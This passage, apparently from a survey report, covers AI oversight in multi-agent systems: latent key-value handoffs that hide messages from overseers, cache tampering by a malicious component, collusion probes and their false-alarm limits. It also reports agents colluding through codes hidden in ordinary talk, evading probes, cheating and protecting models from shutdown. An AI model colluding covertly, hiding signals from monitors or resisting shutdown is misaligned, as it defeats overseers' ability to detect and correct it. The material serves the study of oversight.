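Lee and colleagues rewarded the English agent for text that a separate language model scored as plausible. This restored most of the lost English, and the German improved too. They suggest that the constraint pushed the agents towards grammatical, fluent sentences. However, DeepSeek's penalty for mixing languages reduced performance, so developers cannot assume that they can keep messages readable without making performance worse.

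A plausible sentence may still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" and sends "democracy is a political system". The message would earn a reward for good English, and the receiver could learn what it stood for. This would be worse for an overseer than gibberish, because the overseer could see that something was wrong with gibberish.

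They dealt with this by also rewarding messages that helped an independent model find the picture the caption described. On its own, this reward only raised the English score from 12.4 to 14.2, but combined with the reward for plausible English, it gave the best results. The developer of a repair system could similarly reward the planner when an independent model, given only the message, correctly predicts which lines the coder will change. This would discourage private shorthand, but it would do less to prevent plans that describe the change accurately without giving the reason for it.

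Developers can also supply the right words directly. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) trained small agents to hunt prey on a grid while learning to describe what they saw in a simple language of compass directions. They outperformed agents that had invented their own signals. The method requires a program that can produce the correct description of every scene, and nobody has such a program for software repair plans.

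Lazaridou and colleagues had a language model generate several candidate messages and trained the system to choose among them. This method worked better than the others they tried for communicating with people. The candidates remain ordinary sentences, but a choice among 16 of them can still carry up to 4 hidden bits.

Another approach is to accept that meanings may shift and check for it. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests agents on the same events and certifies only the terms they apply in the same way, repeating the test to catch later drift. Fine-tuned language models disagreed 51% less when restricted to certified terms. But the planner and coder could pass the test if both used "tax" to mean a fault in the dates, so an overseer would also need to test a person, or a model that has not trained with them, on the same events.

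The remaining proposals concern which text the reward affects. The AI safety researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Abram Demski have proposed dividing a model into one part that reasons and another that presents the result, which creates a new component boundary for oversight. Pressure to look acceptable would then fall on the presenter, and an overseer could read the reasoner's text before the presenter revised it. The protection depends on training the two parts separately, because a reasoner that shares the presenter's reward or weights comes under the same pressure.

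OpenAI says it hides a model's reasoning from the graders that score its answers, so that training does not reward reasoning for looking good. The equivalent in the repair system is to set μ to zero and use the monitor only to raise alarms or stop work. But a developer cannot hide the planner's message from the coder, and under joint training the coder's success acts as a grade on that message. The monitor's verdicts can also affect training indirectly. If a team discards every version of the system that sets off alarms and keeps the first one that does not, it has selected for messages the monitor passes, even though the monitor never contributed to the reward.

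## Engineering tests of replacing text with internal states

A language model writes one token at a time, so if the planner sends the coder a 500-token message, the coder must wait for 500 rounds of calculation. It must then turn the words back into numbers before it can use them. Developers can skip most of this by passing along numbers the planner has already computed. Liu (2026) surveys eighteen such methods in *Beyond Tokens* and adds that each written token discards the alternatives and the probabilities the model assigned to them. Developers could therefore replace readable messages simply to improve speed and accuracy, even if no component is trying to hide anything.

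### The key-value cache

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token. The query represents roughly what the token needs from earlier text, the key what kind of information the token offers, and the value the information itself. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values:

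Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here d is the length of each query and key, and softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If two earlier tokens score 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so most of the result comes from the first token.

A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache, since they stay the same as the text grows and don't need to be computed again. It uses the earlier text only through this cache when choosing its next token. *Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to connect components. A second copy of the model that receives the cache can continue much as if it had processed the text itself.

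### How a cache takes the place of a message

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, which has the same planner, critic, refiner and solver as DiffMAS. The planner hands off to the critic.

1. The planner reads its instructions and the question, which fills its cache with keys and values for those tokens.
2. Instead of choosing a word, the planner feeds the output of its last layer back in as its next input, after a fixed conversion that makes it resemble ordinary input. It repeats this up to 80 times, and each repetition adds to the cache.
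3. The software copies the planner's cache from every layer and places it in front of the critic's own.
4. The critic does its own wordless steps, drawing on both sets of keys and values, and passes the enlarged cache to the refiner.
5. The solver, at the end of the chain, writes the answer in words.

An overseer who logs what the planner sends to the critic finds no text, because the planner sends its keys and values instead of writing a message. The planner and critic must have the same weights, since a different model could not use those keys and values without some form of translation.

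Other methods pass on less than a full cache. Liu compares three kinds of content.

| What the sender passes | What it carries | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, the numbers that stand for tokens as they enter the model | The general meaning of a word, or a blend of several candidate words | The context and the sender's calculations |
| Hidden states, the output of a layer for particular tokens | Those tokens as the model interprets them in context, with some intermediate reasoning | The keys needed to look back at earlier tokens |
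| The full key-value cache | Keys and values for every token at every layer | Very little, so the receiver can resume where the sender stopped |

The limits on message size discussed earlier also fail with these formats. Liu puts one token at 17 bits at most, so a 500-token message cannot exceed about 8,500 bits. In one experiment, described below, the caches took up about 279 megabytes per question, or 2.2 billion bits, enough to hold some 17 million of the tester's database keys. A cache from an honest sender carries far less information than its size allows, but an overseer who distrusts the sender has to plan for the maximum.

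### The gains that developers report

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS, without any extra training, on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. They report that, with the four components in sequence, it performed on average 14.6% better than a single model and 2.8% better than the same components exchanging text. It produced 71% fewer tokens than the text version and ran four times as fast.

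| Test | Single model | Text | Caches | Tokens, text and caches | Seconds per run, text and caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.1% | 92.3% | 93.8% | 2,324 and 860 | 1,739 and 543 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 53.0% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 4,260 and 1,555 | 1,923 and 928 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 74.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 4,593 and 1,866 | 1,619 and 497 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 38,596 and 8,953 | 2,808 and 688 |
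| GPQA-Diamond | 39.9% | 43.4% | 45.5% | 17,986 and 4,571 | 5,771 and 854 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from using four components, which is also possible with text. In the 24 comparisons that Zou and colleagues tabulate for the sequential arrangement, caches were more accurate than text by an average of about 1.5 percentage points, so the 2.8% is probably a relative figure. The time savings are much larger and more consistent.

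Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connected different models by training a small network to translate one model's cache into a form another can use. With a sender of 0.5 billion parameters and a receiver of 0.6 billion, the receiver's average score on four tests was 37.0% alone, 42.6% with a text message from the sender and 48.0% with the sender's translated cache. In a timing test, the text handoff took 1,596 milliseconds, of which the sender spent 1,312 writing 80 tokens. The cache handoff, which required no writing by the sender, took 445 milliseconds.

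Only part of that gain came from communication. Training the receiver further with no sender raised its average to 41.5%, and linking it to a copy of itself raised the average to 46.4%. Only about the last 1.5 points required a different model. The models are also tiny by current standards.

Jin and colleagues give developers another reason to prefer caches: text handoffs often fail when the record is long and cluttered. They took 100 mathematics problems that a model had solved, mixed sentences from unrelated problems into its working, and had a second copy finish the solutions. With ten unrelated sentences added, the second copy solved 47% of the problems from text and 93% from a cache. In another test, the receiver followed an instruction buried in the middle of a long document 16% of the time from text and 73% from a cache. This reliability would help an honest planner, but presumably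 also anyone who had planted an instruction in the document.

Full caches are large, and other researchers are finding ways to send less data. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (Li, An and Du, 2026) kept 10% to 20% of the cache from each component's prompt and stayed close to the original accuracy. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) passed on the cache from a single layer, which cut the data by a factor of 28 to 36. This method consistently beat full caches, by up to 23.3 percentage points. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that it can match text in accuracy and beats text on several tests. Where it only matched text, full caches probably did worse than text, which casts some doubt on the accuracy advantage that Zou and colleagues report.

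### Whether the receiver uses what the sender worked out

A better score does not prove that the receiver used the sender's reasoning, because any well-formed cache might help. Cheng, Das and Ramnath tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (August 2026) by swapping only the cache given to the receiver in the released LatentMAS software. They kept the receiver, its instructions and the question the same.

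The main comparison shuffled the caches within each batch, so that every receiver got a genuine cache computed for some other question. The value of the content is then

τ = P(correct | this question's cache) − P(correct | another question's cache)

Both conditions use the same set of caches, so any difference in results can come only from whether each cache is matched to its question. Other tests used caches filled with zeros, or with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the real cache.

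The first tests used questions that the receiver could not answer alone. The sender was given four invented pairings, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered all 1,500 questions correctly. It got 24% right with a cache from a similar list that did not contain the answer, and 11% with a cache from another question. In that last case, about 64% of its answers matched the other question's list, so it was clearly using what it received. Four other models showed the same pattern, although one reached only about 85% with the right cache.

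On ordinary tests, where the receiver could work out the answer for itself, the difference almost vanished.

| Model and test | Right cache | Another question's cache | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 90.8% | 89.2% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.7% | 93.7% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 96.6% | 97.0% | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 75.2% | 74.8% | +0.4 |
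| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.0% | −0.4 |

On MedQA, the receiver scored 14.7 points lower when given a cache of zeros. Only 0.4 of those points depended on having the cache for the right question, and the rest depended on having any real cache.

In all seven comparisons with Qwen3 models, Cheng and colleagues showed that the content added less than 2.8 points. They chose that margin to match the 2.8% advantage that Zou and colleagues claim. If that percentage is relative, the claimed advantage is smaller than 2.8 points and the margin is generous. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the estimate rules out the 1.5-point advantage over text that Zou and colleagues report. On MedQA, it can't rule out their reported advantage of 0.3 points, because the content could add as much as 2.1. A model from a second family also showed no advantage, but its results varied too much to establish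 the 2.8-point limit.

Two other methods did poorly on the same invented pairings. With the translation network that Fu and colleagues released, the receiver did no better with the right cache than with one from another question. KVComm, which passes on only some layers, gained about 9 points from the right cache, compared with 89 for LatentMAS. The test used only one configuration of each method, so better-tuned versions might transmit more.

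The audit did not compare caches with text, so it does not show that text would have done as well. But it suggests that on standard tests developers give up readable messages mainly for speed. The coder in the software-repair system depends on facts that only the planner has, and LatentMAS caches transmitted private facts almost perfectly when the receiver depended on them. An overseer therefore has to assume that an unreadable handoff can carry whatever the coder needs, including instructions the overseer would have stopped.

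### What an overseer loses

An overseer cannot read a cache, correct a phrase in it or have an independent model reword it. Using models from different developers on either side of a boundary makes a shared code less likely, but this is also harder with latent handoffs, because the simplest ones require identical weights.

Passing a full cache also weakens control over what information each component has, the control that Drexler's safety argument depends on most. In the text version of the repair system, the coder never receives information about the accountant or the explanations that the planner rejected. A LatentMAS cache covers everything the sender read and worked out and, according to *SkillMem* (2026), the context that earlier components passed along. If the tester's instructions contain the database key, a full cache gives the coder access to it even if the tester did not intend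 to share it. *KVMark* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) mentions a system called LCGuard that alters caches before they are shared to make such private inputs harder to recover.

When components pass internal states instead of text, an overseer can still keep a secret from every component, block a handoff, or save a cache and replay it. The overseer could also use the swap that Cheng and colleagues used, giving the coder a cache from an unrelated job. If the coder still makes the same repair, the planner's message had little effect on it. If the repair changes, the message mattered, though the overseer still does not know what the message meant.

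### When one component is faulty or malicious

In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied a design that keeps some text. Several specialists each hold part of the evidence. Each writes a short statement, which a verifier can read, and sends its full cache to a coordinator that gives the final answer.

When the specialists were honest, a 4-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer to 22 of 65 questions that required combining evidence when it used caches, and to 15 with text alone, although the researchers call the statistical support for this difference weak. Removing an essential specialist changed 10 of 21 correct answers, which fits the audit's finding that content matters when the receiver lacks the facts.

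In tests with a malicious specialist, false evidence steered some of the coordinator's answers, and crude corruption of the caches reduced the coordinator's score almost to zero. The verifier missed the corruption because the written statements still looked normal. A check for caches with unusually large numbers caught the crude cases, but tampering designed to pass that check went undetected and cut exact answers from 21 to 5. On 100 questions from another test, similar tampering cut exact answers from 47 to 16, again without detection.

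A malicious specialist can also lie in text, and a coordinator may believe it. But the false statement stays in the record, where the verifier can compare it with the evidence and an investigator can find it later. With a cache, the verifier can approve an honest-looking statement while the coordinator acts on something else.

### Partial substitutes for reading

The most direct substitute is to turn the internal states back into words. LatentMAS has a debugging mode that does this, and Zou and colleagues found that its wordless steps occupy nearly the same region of the model's internal space as ordinary tokens, which suggests that some of their content can be translated. But they also calculate that, for the 8-billion-parameter model, one wordless step can hold as much as 377 tokens of text. If so, a complete account of 40 steps could take about 15,000 tokens, and an overseer reading a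 shorter translation would have to guess what it left out.

An overseer could also give the cache to another copy of the model and ask it to describe the contents, but the copy's description might be dishonest, just as its interpretation of a suspicious text might be. Or the overseer could train a probe, a small program that looks for one kind of information in the states, such as a plan to deceive. A probe has the same limits as the extractor Drexler suggested for unreadable messages.

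Integrity checks address the narrower problem of tampering in transit. Brito and Baquero had each specialist's software compute a code from the cache, the written statement, the sender's identity and a secret key, so that any later change to the cache would make the code invalid. The check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 that the researchers had altered. In the 100-question test, the coordinator could then use the written statements instead, which restored its score to 46 exact answers. But a malicious specialist can compute a valid code for a malicious cache.

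Beheshti and Xu tried to close this gap by hiding a faint keyed pattern, or watermark, in the numbers of the cache. They report detecting it in all 1,500 handoffs they checked, with no false alarms. In another test, they correctly identified all 17 layers that an attacker had changed. They present the watermark as protection against compromised senders, but they acknowledge that a compromised component could mark a corrupted cache, since each component holds its own key. Checks on later handoffs only partly address this. Neither the code nor the watermark tells an overseer what a cache means.

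Liu sees the field settling on a hybrid scheme, with text for final answers and justifications and internal states for messages between components. The overseer would then have no text to read between components, and would have roughly what they get from an undivided agent. Adding a short written summary to each cache of internal states helps less than it appears to, because nothing forces the summary to match the cache.

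A stricter hybrid would have the planner write its full message and send a cache computed only from that text and its other logged input. An overseer with the same model could recompute the cache from the log and compare it with the one sent, allowing for rounding. A mismatch would mean that the sent cache depended on something outside the log. The coder would not have to read the message, but the planner would still have to write it, and writing took longer than reading in the timings by Fu and colleagues.

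### Drexler's proposal for a machine language

Two years after his report on AI services, Drexler argued in *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021) that machines should have their own language, richer than words and easier to compute with. In a longer report, *QNRs*, he objected that natural language has impoverished syntax and a fixed vocabulary of separate words that training cannot adjust by small degrees. Quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs, would replace each word with an embedding and each sentence with a graph, a set of points joined by labelled links.

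The planner's message might become two points, one for the function that selects sales and one for sales on the last day of the month, joined by a link meaning "wrongly excludes". Each point would carry an embedding that holds more detail than a phrase could.

Drexler expected systems built this way to be more interpretable than today's large models, partly because the parts of a graph stay separate and a reader can examine one claim at a time. A cache has no such divisions. The representations would also draw on existing human writing, and *QNRs* proposes them for communication with people as well as between agents. *QNR Prospects*, a 2022 review, describes structures that combine ordinary words with neural representations of their meanings, which would give a reader a familiar starting point. Drexler also wanted much of the knowledge kept in a large shared store. In *QNR prospects are important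 for AI alignment research*, he accepts that agents may still need opaque representations for skilled action and fluent conversation, and treats the store as a complement to them.

The review presents the idea as a way for Drexler's services to stay competitive beyond human-level ability. It therefore offers a possible answer to Ngo's objection that systems with human-readable interfaces would lose to systems that learn their own. However, a readable label beside an unreadable embedding is much like a written statement beside a cache, and the experience of Brito and Baquero suggests that the receiver may act on the part that nobody can read. Joint training could also change what the embeddings mean while the labels stay the same. Engineering work since 2021 has mostly passed on states that models already produce, which is easier, but these states have none of the structure Drexler proposed.

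### Use outside research

None of these papers names a commercial product whose components use latent handoffs. Liu's survey runs to July 2026 and covers research methods, most of them built on open-weight models. The lack of named products is weak evidence that none exist, because a company could switch to latent handoffs internally and customers would see the same written answers.

Commercial systems store caches and move them between machines. Brito and Baquero cite DistServe and Mooncake, which do this to serve requests more efficiently. Liu distinguishes this reuse from latent messages because its purpose is to avoid repeating a calculation, not to pass new information to another component. Still, some of the machinery for moving caches already exists. Replacing a model's messages with caches requires access to its internals, which the company running the model has but a developer renting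 it through a text-only interface does not.

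## Trials of monitors

Suppose the components of a system send one another 100,000 messages in a day, and 100 of these are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

Most of the alarms are false because harmful messages are rare. If there were 10 harmful messages instead of 100, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. With 100 harmful messages, catching every one would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, but lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it from 8% to 47%.

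False alarms also make it disruptive to block messages. If a repair takes 50 messages and false alarms occur independently, an overseer who stopped work at every alarm would interrupt about 40% of honest repairs.

Researchers often report a monitor's AUROC, which can hide a problem with false alarms. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen case of collusion a higher score than a randomly chosen honest case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a monitor scores every case of collusion at 5, 95% of honest cases at 0 and the other 5% at 10. Its AUROC is 0.95, close to perfect, but it cannot catch any collusion without also flagging 5% of honest cases. The share of collusion a monitor catches at a 1% false-alarm rate is more informative for an overseer.

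### Card counting at a watched table

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that read text with monitors that examine a model's internal activity. In the test that was hardest for the text-reading monitors, four agents play blackjack and two of them collude. One colluder tracks the cards already dealt to tell when the remaining deck favours the player, and the other needs that information to decide how much to bet. Before the game, the two privately agree on a code for hiding this information in ordinary table talk. The researchers ran 20 games with collusion, each with a new code, and 20 without.

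AI monitors that read the table talk could not tell collusive games from the others unless they had seen examples of the type of code involved. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, collusive or not, when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour. A Claude Sonnet monitor that had seen examples of collusion in committee discussions, but none from the card game, caught 11 of the 20 collusive games.

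The alternative was a probe, here looking for signs of collusion in a model's internal numbers. Rose and colleagues trained their probes on committees of four agents choosing between two options. In half the runs, two members had instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning. There were 50 scenarios from 17 fields, including medicine and finance. Training found a direction *d* in the model's internal numbers along which colluders tended to score higher than honest agents. The score of a new agent with internal numbers *z* is

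s = z · d

The researchers then combined the four agents' scores in several ways. The simplest method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.7, which suggests that two agents stand apart. Scores of 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 give only 0.2. This method assumes that the overseer knows how many agents would collude. A third method ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' internal numbers are, since exchanging a hidden signal may change how agents process the same conversation.

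The best method for each of the four models tested reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 without any training on blackjack. Mediafax's *Studiu Oxford* names the models as Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 32B and GPT-OSS-20B, which anyone can download. On Llama, the similarity-based method caught every collusive game with no false alarms.

The probes did much worse in six other unfamiliar settings, including sabotaged code reviews, stock manipulation and slanted news. On Llama, the best method caught 38% of the collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one group in 1,000 colluded, fewer than 4% of that method's alarms would be real.

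Even these figures rest on few honest runs, 20 for blackjack and 36 for the six settings. With no false alarms in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With none in 36 runs, it could be as high as 8%. A trial needs hundreds of honest runs to establish a false-alarm rate near 1%.

Mediafax reports that detection required monitoring both colluding agents, which is certainly true of methods that compare agents. But all the methods did well on blackjack with Llama, including the one that uses only the highest score, so a signal from one colluder may sometimes be enough. In practice the overseer has to monitor every agent, because nobody knows in advance which ones to watch. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and 20 agents can form more than a million. Rose and colleagues argue that no single test is likely to be best for every group size and signal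 strength, and no method did best on all their models and tasks.

Larger models may also be harder to monitor this way. The project's supervisor, Christian Schroeder de Witt, said there were early signs of this, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты изобрели тайный язык для карточного сговора — и обманули систему слежения* (2026).

### Whether probes detect a decision or an instruction

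All the colluders in the committees had received an instruction to collude, and none of the honest agents had. A probe could therefore separate the two groups perfectly by detecting the instruction, even if it could not tell what an agent had decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. They ran 2,500 committee discussions on the same 50 scenarios, along with 1,476 code reviews.

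| What the probe had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers, using the published Oxford method | 0.46 |
| Colluders from refusers, after training on both | 1.00 |
| The same, with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 |
| Agents that freely chose to join from those that freely refused, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into their weights from honest agents, with no instruction | 0.995 |

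The published method did no better than guessing. Training on refusers seemed to solve the problem, but the probe relied mostly on text like the extra sentence in which the refusers said they had declined. The fall to 0.61 may slightly exaggerate the weakness, since removing the instruction also gives the probe a kind of input that was not in its training data.

The free-choice test is the best evidence that a probe can detect a decision, because every agent received the same instruction and the probe had to learn from what the agents chose. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught only 45% of attempts to collude. The result was much stronger for agents with goals trained into their weights, in a test that Mohsin and Rahman registered in advance. The probe identified these agents even from messages written before any of them had publicly argued for the group's target. However, the researchers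 acknowledge that it may have detected some other trace of the training.

A probe that detects instructions has limited value to the overseer of a software-repair system, who wrote the components' standing instructions and already knows them. The probe would be useful if an outsider had planted an instruction in a file that the coder reads, but much less useful if two components had learned to collude during joint training, because there would be no instruction to find.

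Test results also depend on when a monitor is scored. Rose and colleagues scored each committee after its vote. Mohsin and Rahman found that a trivial rule, which only checks for votes for the colluders' option, reaches an AUROC of 0.990 at that point but detects nothing before the vote. An overseer who wants to stop a bad decision needs to know how well a monitor performs before the vote.

Monitors that read text face a different limit, which is that colluders may reveal little in public. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the group's target in public before the vote. Even a monitor that was given every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Probes compare well with such a monitor partly because the public discussion contains so little evidence. A colluder on a committee can stay quiet and then vote. The planner in a repair system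 can stay quiet less easily, because the coder cannot work without its message, but a reviewer could collude just by passing a bad repair.

Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on something closer to that last case. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept their messages too short for either to check the work properly. Nobody had told the agents to collude, but in 229 of 480 rounds at least one behaved in a way that the researchers counted as collusion. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three of the five methods did no better than guessing.

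Only two of the 229 cases contained any stated reasoning about collusion, and the researchers do not know whether the agents were colluding or just judging badly. An overseer may not need to know, because a monitor could compare each approval with the evidence the reviewer had received and reject any approval that the evidence did not support.

Agents may also change their behaviour when they know about a probe. Mohsin and Rahman describe an experiment in which Das and colleagues warned colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. A probe with a fixed alarm threshold then caught fewer colluders. Its AUROC hardly changed, because colluders still tended to score higher than honest agents, but more of them scored below the threshold.

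### Looking for collusion in behaviour

Probes, like latent handoffs, require access to a model's internals. An overseer without that access can look at what the agents do instead. *Colosseum* (2026) gives agents a shared task with a known best possible joint result, then measures their regret, which is how far they fall short of it. Suppose several components share a computer that can complete at most 100 jobs a day. If two of them take more computer time than they need and the group completes only 82, the regret is 18.

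Poor planning could cause the same shortfall as collusion, so *Colosseum* combines regret with AI judges that read the messages. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* says that most of the models tested were susceptible to collusion when they had a secret channel. Auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims before false information could spread significantly reduced collusion, but an overseer can audit the channel only after discovering it.

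Regret works best when collusion damages the result the overseer measures. If a planner and coder put a security hole in the accountant's program, the sales report can still be correct and the job finish on time. For most software repairs, nobody can calculate the best possible result either. An overseer could use regret for tasks with a clear measure of success, such as dividing computing time or scheduling work, but would need another method to find the security hole.

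A further approach is to look for statistical traces that collusion leaves across many runs. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designed a detector for agents that belong to different organizations, such as suppliers bidding for contracts on a shared platform. It uses only messages, calls to outside tools and their timing, and it may see only some of these. It combines five kinds of evidence:

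- whether an agent's output predicts who wins or what the group decides
- whether that connection disappears when the agents' identities are shuffled
- unusual wording
- unusual timing
- unusual patterns of tool use

Suppose one supplier's choice of greeting predicts which rival will win the next contract. If shuffling the suppliers' names often produces an equally strong connection, the original was probably a coincidence. If it almost never does, the overseer has reason to investigate, even without knowing what the greeting means. The connection could still be innocent, for example if both the greeting and the winner depend on the type of contract.

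The detector's alarm threshold is based on honest runs, with target false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. Ghanem plans to test the detector against agents that repeatedly rewrite their code to avoid detection while still passing enough information to collude. These agents know how the detector works but have not seen the honest runs used to set its threshold. The paper includes tables of hit rates before and after the agents adapt, but Ghanem labels every figure as an illustrative placeholder to be replaced by measurements. So far, the paper proposes a test but reports no measured hit or false-alarm rates.

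Ghanem expects detection to get worse as the agents adapt, and worse still if they can use tools, which offer more places to hide a signal. Agents could also spread a message over several sessions so that no single session looks unusual. The hardest case would be an agent that signals by choosing which true statement to make. Strictly formatted tool calls would remove some of the places to hide, as a form does for the planner's messages. No detector, even in theory, can find a signal whose traces exactly match innocent behaviour.

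### Using messages to trace ordinary mistakes

Readable messages are useful even when no component is concealing anything. When a repair fails, they can help the developer find which component made the decisive mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested three ways for a language model to find that mistake in the log. The model either read the whole log at once, checked one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly split the log in two and kept the half it judged to contain the mistake.

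Repeatedly halving a log to find a mistake and checking it one step at a time both take several decisions, any of which can be wrong. In a log of 64 steps, halving takes six decisions, so a model that makes each one correctly 90% of the time will find the right step only 53% of the time. Checking one step at a time avoids judging long stretches of text, but it gives the model many chances to raise a false alarm. If the decisive mistake is at step 40 and the model wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, it will reach step 40 without a false alarm only 45% of the time. Reading the whole log at once takes a single decision, but the model has to pick out one sentence from the entire record.

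Better models will make fewer errors at each step, but *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated tracing was still too weak to replace developers. Tracing is difficult partly because the same system may succeed on one run and fail on the next with identical inputs. Its components may also take quite different routes to the same intermediate result, so comparing the logs line by line is of little use.

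Yan and colleagues met regularly over six months with five developers who build such systems. The developers wanted to compare runs at common checkpoints, such as when the system has worked out a database's structure, and then go back to the original messages when something looked wrong. The researchers' tool, InconLens, proposes these checkpoints automatically.

In the repair system, the planner's message to the coder already serves as a checkpoint. A developer can compare these messages across ten runs and see, for example, that the planner named the right file in seven and the wrong one in three. An undivided agent may not write down its choice of file anywhere, and if the handoff were latent, there would be no text to compare. The comparison is useful only if each message accurately states the planner's plan, but the plan itself can be wrong, since the developer is looking for mistakes.

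### How developers oversee agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work. Twelve used them every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers found participants through professional contacts and their referrals. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because confidentiality rules made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk.

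The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits before an agent began, worked out the plan with it, monitored it as it worked, and reviewed the result. The sample is too small to establish how common each practice is, but it shows that oversight often begins before there are any messages to read. The researchers concluded that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, because agent-written code was difficult to review.

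That shortcut is reasonable when the tests are good and independent of the code, but not when the tester tends to miss the same errors as the coder. The developers were also experienced users at well-resourced companies, so other people probably find oversight harder.

Reviewing work only after it is finished also gives agents time to do damage. Oxford Engineering notes that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lasted several days in July 2026. Preventing this doesn't require a person to watch every message, but someone has to be available to act on an alarm while the agents are working.

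### Staffing and combining monitors

If a person needs five minutes to investigate an alarm, the 1,089 alarms in the opening example would take about 91 hours, or a full working day for more than eleven people. Five minutes is a modest allowance, since a person reading at the speed of the participants who used AGDebugger could read only around 40 messages in that time. The staff would also see eleven false alarms for every real one, and might start to dismiss alarms without investigating them properly.

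A second monitor with the same hit and false-alarm rates as the first can help, depending on how the overseer combines the two.

| Arrangement | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Both must flag the message, errors independent | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Both must flag it, and the second repeats half the first's false alarms | 81 | 500 | 14% |
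| Either may flag it, errors independent | 99 | 1,988 | 5% |

Requiring both monitors to agree reduces the work to about one day for one person, but misses nine more harmful messages. Most of the reduction disappears if the monitors make the same mistakes, as two copies of a model reading the same text are likely to. A text monitor and a probe use different evidence, so they should share fewer errors, although nobody in these trials measured how many.

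The order of the checks also matters. Running a probe only on what a text monitor flags would have missed nearly all the collusion in the committee discussions, because the public messages revealed so little. For that threat, it would be better to run the probe on every agent, which Oxford Engineering says takes relatively little compute, and have a text monitor or a person examine what the probe flags. Reading the messages first makes more sense when a planner openly tells the coder to cheat.

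An overseer can also combine evidence over several sessions, which could catch a signal too weak to justify an alarm in one. Rose and colleagues describe a method in which each group starts with a value of 1. After each round, the monitor multiplies this value by a number based on the latest evidence. For honest groups, that number averages no more than 1, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, then guarantees that at most 1% of honest groups will ever reach 100. If collusion doubles the value each round, the value will pass 100 after seven rounds, when it reaches 128.

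The researchers left large-scale tests of this method for later. Its guarantee depends on knowing how honest groups behave, which an overseer has to learn from examples. Mohsin and Rahman's monitor also relied on honest examples, and they found that its false-alarm guarantee failed when the wording of the agents' instructions changed. They describe a way to restore the guarantee, but a developer would need to check the monitor's false-alarm rate each time they rewrote the components' instructions.

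## Laboratory studies of agents given open channels

Most of the colluders in the trials of monitors had been told to collude. Researchers have also given agents ordinary tasks and approved ways to communicate, then looked at what the agents wrote and did. Without being asked, some of these agents cheated, some objected to the cheating, some protected other models from shutdown, and some coined slang.

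### How cheating spread through a shared library

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026) describes 100 agents working together on mathematics, all running on the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. They had to prove 71 statements written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The statements ranged from simple problems to open conjectures, according to Clark.

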